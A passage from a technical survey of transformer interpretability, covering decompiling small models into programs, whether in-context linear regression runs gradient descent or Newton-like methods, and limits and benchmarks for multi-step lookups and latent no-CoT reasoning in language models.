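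Some failures occur because the program must match the network on long inputs. Six models were nearly perfect up to 50 tokens but mostly wrong beyond 100. When the team required agreement only up to 50 tokens, it could make layer normalisation linear in three of them. It still could not do so in the other three, though they gave the right answers at those lengths.

Models trained from different starting weights also sometimes generalise without decompiling, or decompile without generalising. The team trained ten models on each of the eight algorithmic tasks. On copying with unique pairs, all ten generalised but only seven decompiled. On the interleaved majority task, two decompiled and none generalised. Across all 80 runs, at least six models did one without the other.

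The successes are therefore much stronger evidence than the failures. They show that some small transformers run the short programs theorists had written down, and the evidence is causal and covers the whole network. When a model can't be decompiled, its mechanism remains unknown.

### Pretrained language models

The team doubts that a whole language model could be reduced to a short program, because its training data are so varied, but it may contain short programs for particular tasks. In *Born a Transformer*, Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked whether the limits that C-RASP predicts still matter after pretraining on ordinary text.

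The tasks were retrieval and copying. In retrieval, the model receives a string and then a query token, and must return the neighbour of that token in the string. If the token occurs several times, the task specifies whether to use the first or the last occurrence. C-RASP can find the first, because a running count of the token is 1 there. It can't find the last, because that depends on later tokens, which attention at that position doesn't have access to. For copying, C-RASP has a program only if no token repeats.

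The theory predicts that finding the token to the left of a match is as hard as finding the token to the right, because an "anti-induction" head, which returns the token before a match, is as simple as an induction head, which returns the token after it. It also predicts that forward and backward copying are equally hard.

Veitsman and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using prompts that contained examples and strings of 10 to 50 characters. Every model was better at retrieving to the right than to the left, and at copying forwards than backwards. The models also did badly at retrieving from the first occurrence, which should be learnable according to C-RASP theory, and almost perfectly at forward copying with repeats, which should be hard. C-RASP was therefore a poor predictor of how well these models could do prompted tasks on short strings.

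The researchers traced the preference for the right to a difference in strength between the two kinds of head. Removing induction heads ruined forward copying but barely affected backward copying, and removing anti-induction heads did the reverse. The anti-induction heads were weaker, presumably because pretraining on ordinary text favors predicting what comes next. The proof that the two circuits are equally available did not predict this difference.

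The predicted limit on copying appeared in longer text. The models made occasional mistakes when copying meaningless Latin-like paragraphs of about 500 tokens. Nearly every mistake began at a token that had different successors elsewhere in the paragraph, which leaves an induction head with no unique successor to copy.

After fine-tuning, GPT-2 behaved as the theory predicts. Veitsman and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on each task with inputs of up to 100 tokens and tested it on inputs of 101 to 200. Accuracy stayed at 100% on the six tasks that have C-RASP programs and fell on the four that don't. The difference between left and right largely disappeared, and the relevant heads became stronger. This is good evidence that pretraining had not removed the limit, but it comes from one fairly small model and counts only the runs in which training converged. Current models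 train on far longer inputs, and Veitsman and colleagues leave open whether the limit matters for a model that rarely receives an input longer than its training inputs.

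## Linear regression from examples: ruling out gradient descent by counting steps

The programs in the last section work on symbols, but transformers can also learn a numerical rule from examples in the prompt. The candidate mechanisms for that task come from numerical optimisation. The prompt lists pairs (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, then a new x, and the network must predict its y. Each x is a random vector, and each y is the dot product of x with a hidden weight vector w. Every prompt uses a new w, so the network has to infer the rule from the pairs.

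The standard solution is least squares, which picks the weights with the smallest total squared error on the examples. Calculating it directly means inverting a matrix, so many practical methods approach the answer in steps. This suggests that each layer of the network might perform one step of gradient descent, the most basic of these methods. Researchers have tried to rule out this hypothesis by counting steps, because gradient descent can need far more steps than a transformer has layers.

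### One layer as one gradient step

Gradient descent starts from a guess for w, usually zero, and keeps moving it in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest. One step adds η × Σ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ) xᵢ to the guess, where η is the step size. Starting from zero, the prediction for a new x after one step is

η × Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x).

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, pointed out that this is attention without the softmax, usually called linear attention. The new x supplies the query, each xᵢ is a key and each yᵢ is a value. With the pairs (1, 0) → 3 and (0, 1) → 5, a step size of 1 and the new input (2, 1), the layer outputs 3 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 11, which is correct.

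To allow further steps, the layer also replaces each yᵢ with the error left by the current guess, yᵢ − w·xᵢ. The next layer does the same with these errors, so K layers perform K steps without storing w. In parallel work, Akyürek and others built a gradient step from ordinary transformer layers with feed-forward stages, but that single step needed several layers.

The evidence that a trained single layer of linear attention performs one step of gradient descent is unusually strong. On problems with ten dimensions and ten examples, von Oswald and colleagues found that the trained layer had the same loss as one gradient step, even on inputs of a different scale from those in training. Weights halfway between the trained ones and ones constructed to perform the step worked equally well. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that no single layer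 of this kind can do better. But deeper networks did better than one plain gradient step per layer. They matched GD++, a variant of gradient descent that changes the x's as well as the y's.

### Condition number and the number of steps

Gradient descent takes longer when the examples determine w less evenly. Suppose the second pair above is (0, 0.1) → 0.5 instead. The true weights are still 3 and 5, but this pair contributes much less to the total error, so gradient descent corrects the second weight slowly. The matrix S = Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ now has eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, one for each weight. Its condition number κ, the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest, is 100.

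With a step size of 1, gradient descent finds the first weight in one step. Each step removes 1% of the remaining error in the second weight, so getting within 0.1% of the answer takes 688 steps. The step size can't be much larger, because above 2 the first weight overshoots by more each time.

Newton's iteration approximates the inverse of S with a matrix M and improves it by the rule

M ← 2M − MSM.

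The weights are then M × Σ yᵢxᵢ. For a direction with eigenvalue s, the remaining share of the error is 1 − sM, and each iteration squares it. If M starts as the identity matrix, the share for the second weight starts at 0.99, falls to 0.98, 0.96 and 0.92 over the first three iterations, and is below 0.001 after the tenth.

From this starting point, k Newton iterations give exactly the same weights as 2ᵏ gradient steps. Each gradient step applies the same fixed update, while each Newton iteration combines the accumulated update with itself, doubling the number of gradient steps it covers. The associative scan for tracking shuffled objects uses the same trick.

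| Method | Steps to reach an error of ε grow as | Steps for κ = 100, ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | κ log(1/ε) | 688 with the step size above |
| Conjugate gradient | √κ log(1/ε) | At most about 38 |
| Newton's iteration | log κ + log log(1/ε) | 10 |

Conjugate gradient also uses only gradients, but it chooses each direction based on the earlier ones. In 1983, Nemirovski and Yudin proved a lower bound for all methods that use only gradients. On smooth problems with a single minimum, the number of steps these methods need in the worst case to reach error ε grows at least in proportion to log(1/ε), so each extra correct digit takes about as many steps as the last. Newton's iteration, once it is close to the solution, roughly doubles the number of correct digits with each step.

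### Twelve layers against 2,000 steps

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) used these rates to test the hypothesis in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style transformer, with softmax attention and 8 heads per layer, on problems with 20 dimensions and up to 40 examples. To see how the answer developed, they froze the network and probed each layer by training a new output stage for it. They then compared the pattern of errors at each layer with the errors of Newton's iteration and gradient descent after various numbers of steps.

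Layer 3 best matched 2 Newton iterations, layer 4 matched 5, layer 5 matched 8 and layer 7 matched 14, so the middle layers advanced by about three iterations each. Layer 9 matched 20, and after that both the network and Newton's iteration had nearly reached the least-squares answer. The matching number of gradient descent steps rose much faster, from roughly 200 at layer 7 to around 1,000 at layer 9.

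The team repeated the experiment with inputs from a distribution with condition number 100. Half the eigenvalues were 100 and half were 1, in directions resampled for each prompt, so the network could not learn a single correction that worked for every prompt. Its final predictions still matched those of about 21 Newton iterations, while gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to converge.

(Gradient descent is slow even in the first experiment, where the distribution has a condition number of 1. Forty random examples in 20 dimensions don't cover all directions equally, so S itself typically has a condition number in the tens, and a far higher one when the network has seen only about 20 examples.)

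By contrast, an LSTM trained on the same task did not improve its predictions from layer to layer. Its errors most resembled those of online gradient descent, which updates the weights using one example at a time.

### The exclusion and its premises

Written out, the argument against gradient descent has four premises.

1. At condition number 100, gradient descent needs about 2,000 steps to predict as well as the network.
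2. Other methods that rely on gradients alone can't be fast enough either.
3. One layer performs at most a few steps.
4. The network has 12 layers.

If all four hold, the network isn't running gradient descent or any close variant of it. Its 12 layers would have to perform 2,000 steps, an average of about 167 per layer, with many more in the later layers than in the early ones.

The measured step count seems sound for plain gradient descent. The claim about other gradient methods is less secure, because the classical limit concerns the worst case over problems of any dimension. On a 20-dimensional regression problem, conjugate gradient in exact arithmetic reaches the least-squares answer in at most 20 steps, however large the condition number. When Fu and colleagues compared conjugate gradient with the network, it matched layer 6 best at about 7 steps and matched the last layers closely by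 about 40. That is three or four steps per layer on average, hardly more than the number of Newton iterations they attribute to each layer. The case against conjugate gradient therefore depends on the network speeding up from layer to layer in a way the method doesn't, which is weaker evidence than showing that the network has too few layers for the steps.

The classical limit also assumes that a method obtains one gradient per step. An attention layer processes all positions in parallel, so it could in principle evaluate the gradient at many different guesses at once. In 20 dimensions, 21 well-chosen guesses are enough to determine S.

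### How much can one layer do?

No theorem establishes the cap on steps per layer for the network that Fu and colleagues trained, but there are proven limits for simpler networks. Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning* that a network with linear or ReLU attention and no feed-forward stages needs a number of layers proportional to log κ to handle every problem with condition number up to κ. If each layer may only update the y's, as in gradient descent with a fixed correction for the shape of the data, the required number grows as √κ.

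The proof uses the fact that multiplying every x and y in the examples by the same factor leaves the right answer unchanged. The output of a linear-attention network is a polynomial in that factor, and a low-degree polynomial that is zero when the factor is zero can't stay close to a nonzero constant over a wide range of scales. This argument doesn't apply to ordinary transformers, because softmax isn't a polynomial and layer normalisation can undo a change of scale. Even for the restricted networks, √κ is only 10 when κ is 100, so the theorem doesn't rule out a 12-layer network running gradient descent.

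The constructions don't cap what a layer can do either, because they show only that a certain amount is possible. Fu and colleagues built a transformer that performs k Newton iterations in k + 8 layers, using three layers to set up the calculation and five to read out the prediction. With this construction, 12 layers allow four iterations, and 21 iterations take 29 layers. Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?*, needed only three extra layers, but that still allows only nine iterations in 12 layers. So if the trained network runs Newton's iteration, it does so in a more compressed way than either construction. Evidence about network width also suggests compression. The construction by Fu and colleagues stores at least two 20-dimensional vectors at each position, or 40 numbers, yet one-head networks only 32 numbers wide learned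 to imitate least squares.

This leaves the argument somewhat lopsided, because it assumes that a layer can perform three Newton iterations, though nobody has shown how, but cannot perform 167 gradient steps. The assumption is reasonable given how far apart the two numbers are, but it is a judgement of plausibility.

Part of the apparent speed probably comes from how Fu and colleagues set up the comparison. They start M as a multiple of S, which makes it very small in the directions where it needs to be large. In the two-weight example, starting from S instead of the identity raises the number of iterations from 10 to 17, and for badly conditioned problems in general it roughly doubles the number. A network trained on a known distribution need not start from such a poor M. The comparison with gradient descent avoids this problem. Between layers 7 and 9, the number of gradient descent steps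 needed to match the network slightly more than doubled with each layer. By that measure, each layer is equivalent to one or two Newton iterations from a good starting point.

Giannou and colleagues reached a similar figure in a different way. Each layer of linear attention multiplies its input by itself twice, so one layer can produce the third power of a matrix and two layers can produce the ninth. Newton's iteration reaches the third power after one step and the seventh after two, while a third-order version of it reaches the fifth and the seventeenth. Linear attention should therefore be able to beat ordinary Newton's iteration slightly, but not the third-order version. Their trained linear-attention networks, with up to six layers, fell between the two.

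But those networks followed Newton's iteration only on inputs like those seen in training. When the team moved one coordinate of the new x outside its training range, the outputs stopped following a straight line, which they would have kept following if the network had calculated a weight vector and applied it. So a network can match an algorithm on its training distribution without running that algorithm in general. Gatmiry and colleagues proved that a deep linear-attention network can be perfect on its training distribution and still have a large error on another distribution, even though the distance between the two shrinks exponentially with depth. Networks that reuse the same weights in every layer are more robust, under mild conditions on the training data.

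### Several methods fit equally well

Fu and colleagues conclude that the network uses some second-order method, meaning one that uses how the slope of the error changes as well as the slope itself. They don't claim that the method is Newton's iteration specifically. BFGS, which builds up an estimate of the inverse matrix from successive gradients, also advanced steadily with the layers, from layer 6 to layer 11 in the first experiment and from layer 4 to layer 11 at condition number 100.

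GD++ makes even this distinction less clear. *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (Vladymyrov et al., 2024) proved that it converges in about log κ + log log(1/ε) steps, the same rate as Newton's iteration. Each layer takes an ordinary gradient step on the y's but also multiplies every x by I − γS, where γ is a learned number. This shrinks the x's most in the directions where S has the largest eigenvalues. If S has eigenvalues of 1 and 0.01, choosing γ well in each layer lowers the condition number from 100 to about 25, then 6.6, then 1.9, so gradient descent converges quickly after three layers.

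GD++ was already the best description of the deeper networks of von Oswald and colleagues. In a later revision of their paper, Fu and colleagues counted the new theorem as support for their view, because it shows that GD++ implicitly approximates the inverse. The two groups therefore disagree less about what deep networks do than about whether to call it gradient descent. The step count is evidence against gradient descent on examples that stay the same from layer to layer, but it can't rule out a gradient step in every layer if each layer also changes the data.

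Training can also produce methods that nobody had proposed. Vladymyrov and colleagues trained linear transformers on prompts with noisy y's, varying the noise level between prompts. The transformers learned a procedure with a momentum-like term, which carries over part of earlier updates, and a rescaling that depended on the noise. This procedure performed better than GD++, which behaved as though every prompt had the same noise level.

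Most of this evidence comes from comparing outputs or probes. Patching could test the mechanism more directly, because the two methods store different things. In GD++, the vector at each example should contain a reshaped x that later layers use in place of the original. In the Newton construction, each position keeps the original x beside a second vector, and later layers need both. Swapping one of these vectors between prompts with the same w but different x's would show which the network relies on.

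### An exact answer without steps

Counting steps assumes that the network uses an iterative method at all. With a single input variable, least squares has a simple formula. The prediction for a new input u is

ȳ + (C/V)(u − x̄),

where x̄ and ȳ are averages over the examples, V is the variance of the x's and C is their covariance with the y's. The difficult part for a network is the division by V, since attention and ReLU units only add, multiply and compare.

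*In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (Hagiwara, 2026) constructs a model with two layers of linear attention that uses layer normalisation to divide. The first layer subtracts the averages. The second produces the vector (V, c, −c, −V), where c is a tiny number proportional to C. The standard deviation of these four entries is almost exactly V/√2, so normalisation turns c into √2·c/V.

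Hagiwara also reports that a trained network used this calculation. The network was trained with the least-squares prediction as its target and a penalty that pushes weights towards zero. An earlier version of the construction, in Hagiwara's *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026), relied on long prompts and only partly explained the trained network. The newer result is one experiment on the simplest possible regression problem, but it shows that a network can reach the least-squares answer without approaching it gradually. In 20 dimensions the formula requires a full matrix inverse. Akyürek and others showed that transformer layers can update an inverse for one additional example, again using normalisation to divide. But at one update per layer, 12 layers would be too few for 20 or more successive updates.

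*When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) adds that the benefit of depth in this task depends on the distribution the hidden weights are drawn from. The number of layers a network needs therefore depends partly on its training data, and a count based on a general-purpose algorithm can overestimate it.

### Where gradient descent does appear

In classification, softmax attention is naturally suited to performing one kind of gradient step. Let each label yᵢ be +1 or −1, let zᵢ = yᵢxᵢ, and let the loss be the average of exp(−zᵢ·w), which is large for examples that w misclassifies. Dividing the gradient of this loss by the loss gives minus a weighted average of the zᵢ, where the weights are the softmax of the values −zᵢ·w. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (Zhang and Cao, 2026) uses this to construct a transformer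 in which each layer performs exactly one such normalised step.

They also prove that training finds the layer, though under favourable conditions. They train a single layer to imitate one step of ordinary gradient descent, then apply it repeatedly. The layer learns the normalised version even though its target was the ordinary one. A softmax layer can therefore learn a gradient step when trained to imitate one, but this doesn't show that a deep network trained only to give right answers would divide the work in this way. In Giannou and colleagues' experiments on logistic regression, trained transformers came close to the solution within a few layers, whereas the construction needed at least 11 layers for a single step of Newton's method. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) suggests another candidate for classification, gradient descent on a kernel (a measure of similarity between inputs).

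Depth no longer limits the number of steps when a network writes out intermediate results. In *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025), the network has to output the weight vector itself, and it writes out successive estimates of that vector.

### Language models

It is much less clear whether language models learn from examples in any of these ways. Fu and colleagues describe two conflicting studies from 2023. Dai and others concluded from language tasks that models given examples in a prompt behave like models fine-tuned on those examples by gradient descent. Shen and others argued that real language models don't learn from prompts by gradient descent.

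Some known behaviour of language models fits the regression picture badly. Gradient descent on a whole set of examples gives the same result in any order, but a language model's answers can change when the examples are rearranged. As Gatmiry and colleagues note, language models can also work out the task from examples with random labels. A least-squares fit to random labels would be useless. A model that recognises a familiar task from the form of the examples would behave this way.

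von Oswald and colleagues expected their account to explain only a limited part of the process. Vladymyrov and colleagues called the exact mechanism in large language models a major open problem, and pointed to induction heads as a crucial mechanism in simple cases. The step count can't settle the question for these models. It requires a task with a known sequence of approximate answers to compare with each layer, and most prompts in ordinary language have none.

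## Multi-step lookups and path finding in a single pass

Comparing the number of steps with the number of layers is simpler when each step is a lookup. To answer "What is the profession of John's mother?", a network must identify John's mother before it can look up her profession. This task is function composition, which means computing f(g(x)), where g is "mother of" and f is "profession of". In pointer following, the network applies the same function k times, using each result as the next input. Theorists have proved limits on both tasks, and language models make mistakes on both, but at the sizes of real models the limits explain few of the mistakes.

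### What one layer cannot look up

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, studied prompts that list both functions in full and end with a question. They proved that one layer with H heads of dimension d and p bits of precision cannot always answer correctly if

H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n,

where n is the number of entries in each function. The right side is the number of bits needed to write down f. The left side is the number of bits about f that attention can bring to a single position.

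The proof uses a three-player game in which Faye holds f, Grace holds g and Xavier holds x. Faye and Grace each send Xavier a message but can't talk to each other, and Xavier must then give f(g(x)). Grace can send g(x), but Faye doesn't know g(x), so she has to send her whole table. If the three players divide the prompt between them, the attention sums divide as they do in the INDEX argument for induction, and Faye's share is H(d + 1)p bits.

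A layer with 32 heads of dimension 128 at 16 bits can move about 66,000 bits, so the limit starts to apply at roughly 5,300 entries. With 10,000 entries, such a layer must get at least 17% of random questions wrong. This guaranteed minimum rises with the number of entries but never exceeds one third.

Peng and colleagues also point out that the limit can apply even to a single lookup. Suppose a prompt lists many birthplaces and ends with "where was Einstein born?", and the model must answer at the question mark. The first-layer query at the question mark doesn't contain the name "Einstein", so attention can't search for it. If the last token were the name itself, and each fact fitted in one token, a single head could find the entry by the index lookup described in the first section. Adding a second layer also solves the problem, because the first layer can fetch the name and the second can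 then search for it.

Peng and colleagues nevertheless present composition as an inherent weakness of transformers and a root cause of hallucinations, and give examples of language models failing on small tables. The theorem can't explain those failures, because the models have many layers and the tables are small. They acknowledge both of the theorem's restrictions but suspect that the weakness extends to deeper models.

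### Eight lookups in three rounds

A network needs k layers to follow a pointer k times if it makes only one lookup per layer, but far fewer if every position updates its own entry in parallel. Suppose position i starts with the value f(i). In one layer, it attends to position f(i) and copies the value there, which is f(f(i)). Every entry now points two steps ahead instead of one. The next layer extends this to four steps, and the one after that to eight.

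For example, let f send 3 to 7, 7 to 1, 1 to 9, 9 to 4, 4 to 6, 6 to 2, 2 to 8, 8 to 5 and 5 back to 3. Starting from 3, applying f eight times gives 5. The table shows four of the nine entries.

| Length of jump | Entry 3 | Entry 1 | Entry 4 | Entry 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step, at the start | 7 | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| 2 steps, after one round | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 steps, after two rounds | 4 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
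| 8 steps, after three rounds | 5 | 7 | 9 | 6 |

After the first round, entry 3 holds 1, so in the second round it reads entry 1, which holds 4. In the third round it reads entry 4, which holds 5. One more layer lets the position with the question read the answer. This is the associative scan again, with the same operation at every place in the list.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, who proved the one-layer limit for induction, also showed in 2024 that about log₂ k layers are enough for k lookups. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) cites their work as evidence that transformers can learn this method as well as represent it.

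### A limit for deeper networks

The doubling trick depends on combining entries before it is clear which ones will be needed. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, designed a task that prevents this. It has L functions, most of which take two inputs, the previous result and one part of the query. The query comes at the end of the prompt, after all the functions. Positions in a language model attend only backwards, so those holding the functions' entries have no access to the query and can't combine the entries in advance. Only the positions at the end can do the lookups, one after another.

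Chen and colleagues proved that an L-layer network of this kind cannot solve the task if the product of heads, dimension and precision is at most n^(1/16ᴸ), where n is the length of the prompt. With one more layer, a network needs only a constant number of heads and a dimension that grows as a power of log n. If positions could attend in both directions, about log L layers would be enough.

In their proof, Chen and colleagues look for a large set of tables for the early functions that all have the same effect on the later positions. Each layer shrinks this set, but enough tables remain after L layers that some of them require different answers. Unlike the earlier limits on deep transformers, the proof doesn't assume any conjecture about circuits. It relies on information flowing only one way, and they explain that proving a similar limit for two-way attention would imply a breakthrough in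 circuit complexity.

But the result is extremely weak at practical sizes. For the layer described above, the product of heads, dimension and precision is 65,536, or 2¹⁶. The theorem applies to a network with two such layers only when the prompt has at least 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ tokens, a number with more than 1,200 digits. It shows that an extra layer can matter enormously in principle, but it excludes no mechanism in any existing model.

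### Backward chaining in a small transformer

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, worked out how a trained network does such lookups. Each prompt listed the edges of a 16-node tree, followed by a goal, which was always a leaf (a node with no children), and the root. The network had to write the path from the root to the goal. At each fork it had to pick the branch that led to the goal, which could require several steps in one forward pass. The network had six layers, one head per layer and a width of 128. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new ones.

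The model worked backwards from the goal, which is easier because a node may have two children but never more than one parent. For an edge from A to B, the first layer copied A into the position of B. Probes could read the whole edge perfectly at that position after the first layer, but not before it. The same layer copied the goal into the last position of the prompt.

Each later layer could climb one edge. If the last position had reached node B, an attention head attended to the position that stored the edge from A to B and copied the parent, A, to the last position. Brinkmann and colleagues call these heads deduction heads. They resemble the induction circuit, except that they return the token before the match. With six layers, the network could climb at most five edges this way.

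To test this, the team used causal scrubbing, a strict form of patching. If the head in layer 4 writes the node three edges above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees with the same node in that position. The team swapped such outputs for each head, and the network kept nearly all of its performance on paths of up to five edges. This is stronger evidence than ordinary patching provides, because it tests what a head's output represents as well as whether the output matters.

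On longer paths, the network also used token positions it no longer needed for anything else, such as commas. These positions started from other nodes in the tree and climbed in parallel. If the last position had found the path from B through C to the goal, and a spare position had found the path from A through E to B, one attention step could join them. Probes recovered these partial paths after layer 4 with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false detections) of about 93%. Patching the spare positions had no effect for goals up to four edges away, little effect at five, and a large effect beyond that.

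The partial paths didn't fully determine the longer answers. The last two layers also raised the probability of the current node's non-leaf children. When the goal is far away, a leaf child can't be on the path, so this rule often picks the right branch without a search.

Counting one step per layer would have correctly predicted how far the main mechanism reaches, but would have been wrong about the network as a whole. Merging partial paths is closer to the doubling trick, which the network used only in part. Five layers of full doubling would cover 32 edges, enough for every path in these trees, since none has more than 15.

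The order of the edges may explain why the network didn't double its jumps everywhere. In the prompts that Brinkmann and colleagues analysed, edges near the leaves came first, so each edge came before its parent edge and couldn't attend to it. Spare positions near the end of the list could attend to almost the whole list.

### The path-star task

Limits on search in general graphs have little bearing on small ones either. Peng and colleagues show that, if a standard conjecture about computer memory is true, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can decide whether one node is reachable from another for prompts of every length. They note that this limit matters only for chains longer than about the logarithm of the prompt length, or ten steps for a thousand tokens.

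Bachmann and Nagarajan introduced the path-star task in 2024 as a minimal test of planning, and transformers have failed on versions well below that length. The graph has D arms that start at a shared node. The prompt lists the edges in random order and names the end of one arm, and the network must write out that arm. In one of Frydenlund's examples, the arm is 29, 12, 6, 59, 2. Only choosing 12 is difficult, because the network has to trace back from 2 to know which arm to take.

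Frydenlund trained eight-layer transformers on graphs of different sizes. With standard training, the models did not learn the task even on nine-node graphs, where each arm has four edges. Eight layers are enough to trace an arm this long at one edge per layer, and about log M layers are enough for an arm of M nodes. The network can therefore represent a solution that training doesn't find.

The usual training method is part of the cause. It supplies the correct earlier nodes as input, so a network can learn to predict 6 by looking up the edge that leaves 12. It can predict every node after 12 the same way, so only one token per example trains it to trace the arm.

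When Frydenlund hid or randomly replaced some of the earlier nodes during training, transformers learned the task. With node 12 hidden, predicting node 6 requires tracing back from node 2 through node 59, a shorter version of the search needed to predict node 12. Listing each arm's edges in order, while still mixing the arms together, also helped, so the one-way flow of information accounts for some of the difficulty. None of the training changes worked well as graphs grew.

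Others have shown that parity can be written as a path-star problem, which makes the path-star task at least as hard as parity. But Frydenlund's experiments gave little support to the idea that sensitivity makes the task hard to learn.

Saparov and others had more success with less regular graphs. According to Frydenlund, they found that learning depended critically on the shape of the training graphs and got harder as the graphs grew. Having the model write out its search did not solve the difficulty with larger graphs. This suggests that a shortage of layers is not the main cause, because writing out steps gives a model more sequential computation.

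### Two facts in a prompt

Language models can fail at much smaller lookups. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models with up to 8 billion parameters, each on at least a trillion tokens of ordinary text. One test gave a model three birth years, such as "Ann was born in 1987", and three links, such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann". The model had to complete "Bob was born in the year of" without writing any reasoning. No model reliably beat random guessing, which scores 33%. The 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50% when the prompt contained nothing else, but lost most of their advantage over guessing when it also contained 500 unrelated tokens.

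These transformers have 32 layers, each 4,096 numbers wide. A table that assigns one of three years to each of three people takes fewer than 5 bits, while one layer of this width can move roughly 66,000 bits. Neither the one-layer limit nor the limit for deeper transformers comes close to applying. Allen-Zhu attributes the failure to training rather than to what the architecture can represent, and recommends including examples of reasoning over a prompt from early in pretraining.

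Stronger models do far better when the facts are in the prompt. At the start of 2026, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* reported a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 received a table for each lookup. When the prompt repeated the problem and the tables, the model answered two- and three-lookup problems perfectly and four-lookup problems correctly more than 75% of the time. Repetition may help because the entries in the second copy of a table can attend to the question in the first. The task that Chen and colleagues designed is hard because the entries can't attend to the query.

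By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could handle up to ten lookups without an error, according to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*. GPT-5.5 had scored 63% on the same benchmark. The benchmark is part of a suite described in Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The suite uses prompts and restrictions on the output format to stop models from writing reasoning before they answer.

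### Facts stored in the weights

The communication limits don't apply when a model learned the facts in training. Faye's table is then part of the network, so attention doesn't have to carry it. The model may even have stored the final answer directly. *How Well Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) gives the example of a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" may appear together so often in the training data that a model can answer without finding the year.

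Storing facts in weights creates another difficulty, because a network can recall a fact only in the layers that store it. Suppose a 32-layer model stores its facts about capital cities in layers 5 to 15. When asked for the capital of the country where someone was born, it identifies the country in layer 18. It cannot then look up the capital, because none of the 14 remaining layers stores that fact.

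Biran and others named their 2024 paper, *Hopping Too Late*, after this idea. According to the summary in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), they found that models often retrieve the intermediate answer correctly but fail to use it in the higher layers. Researchers can test whether timing is the reason by patching the activation that contains the intermediate answer from a late layer into an earlier one, so that the layers in between can process it. This account may be too simple, however, and *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether models resolve the steps in layer order at all.

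Fine-tuning experiments also suggest that it matters where a model stores facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, that learned invented facts through fine-tuning. The models failed to combine two invented facts, but could combine an invented fact with a real one learned in pretraining. Both tasks require two steps in the same network, so a limit on depth or width can't explain the difference. One possible reason is that fine-tuning puts both invented facts in the same layers, whereas pretraining stores familiar facts in more places.

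### Two- and three-step answers in 2026

*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* also tested models on natural facts that they had to recall, with questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" The set of questions excluded pairs of facts that a model was likely to have seen together.

| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
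| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Every model was at or near chance with four steps. Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4 on these questions, even though it was perfect on three steps when it had the tables. So it had enough layers for three lookups, and it probably had trouble recalling facts at the right point in the computation. The comparison isn't exact, because finding a matching string in a table is also easier than recalling a fact.

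Filler, a count from 1 to 300 after the question, raised the reported scores for Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% on two steps and 18% on three. Gemini's scores are less certain than the others because its reasoning can't be switched off. Filler adds positions but no layers. A model might use the extra positions to work in parallel, as Brinkmann and colleagues' network used its commas, but higher accuracy can't show whether it does.

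GPT-6 Astra also improved on GPT-5.6 Sol when the facts had to be recalled. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani compared the two models on 24 prompts, and the API reported no reasoning tokens for either. Four of the prompts described the same capital in different numbers of steps. To answer, a model had to identify the inventor after whom the capital's airport is named, count the letters in that person's surname, and give the element with that atomic number.

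| Where the chain starts | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Einstein's city of birth | 20% | 0% |
| Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The Danube | 70% | 0% |
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |

Supplying the intermediate answers raised Astra's score from 20% to 100%. Subramani estimates that Astra can handle four or five steps when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol.

Astra's architecture may be relevant. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes it as using recurrent depth, running the same layers more than once. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in a statement quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* that its computational depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, extra depth alone seems unlikely to explain the improvement.

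Subramani suggests that repeating layers gives the model several chances to retrieve facts stored in the early ones. A model that finds an intermediate answer in layer 18 could use layers 5 to 15 again. This would solve the problem of hopping too late without adding much depth. The evidence is weak because the two models may differ in many other ways and, according to Subramani, OpenAI attributes the improvement to greater intelligence rather than recurrence.

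A cleaner test would compare two models trained on the same data, one that runs 16 layers twice and one with 32 separate layers, so that both take the same number of sequential steps. If looping helps because it reuses the layers that store facts, the looped model should have a larger advantage on recalled facts than on facts in the prompt.

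## How much reasoning can happen without being written down

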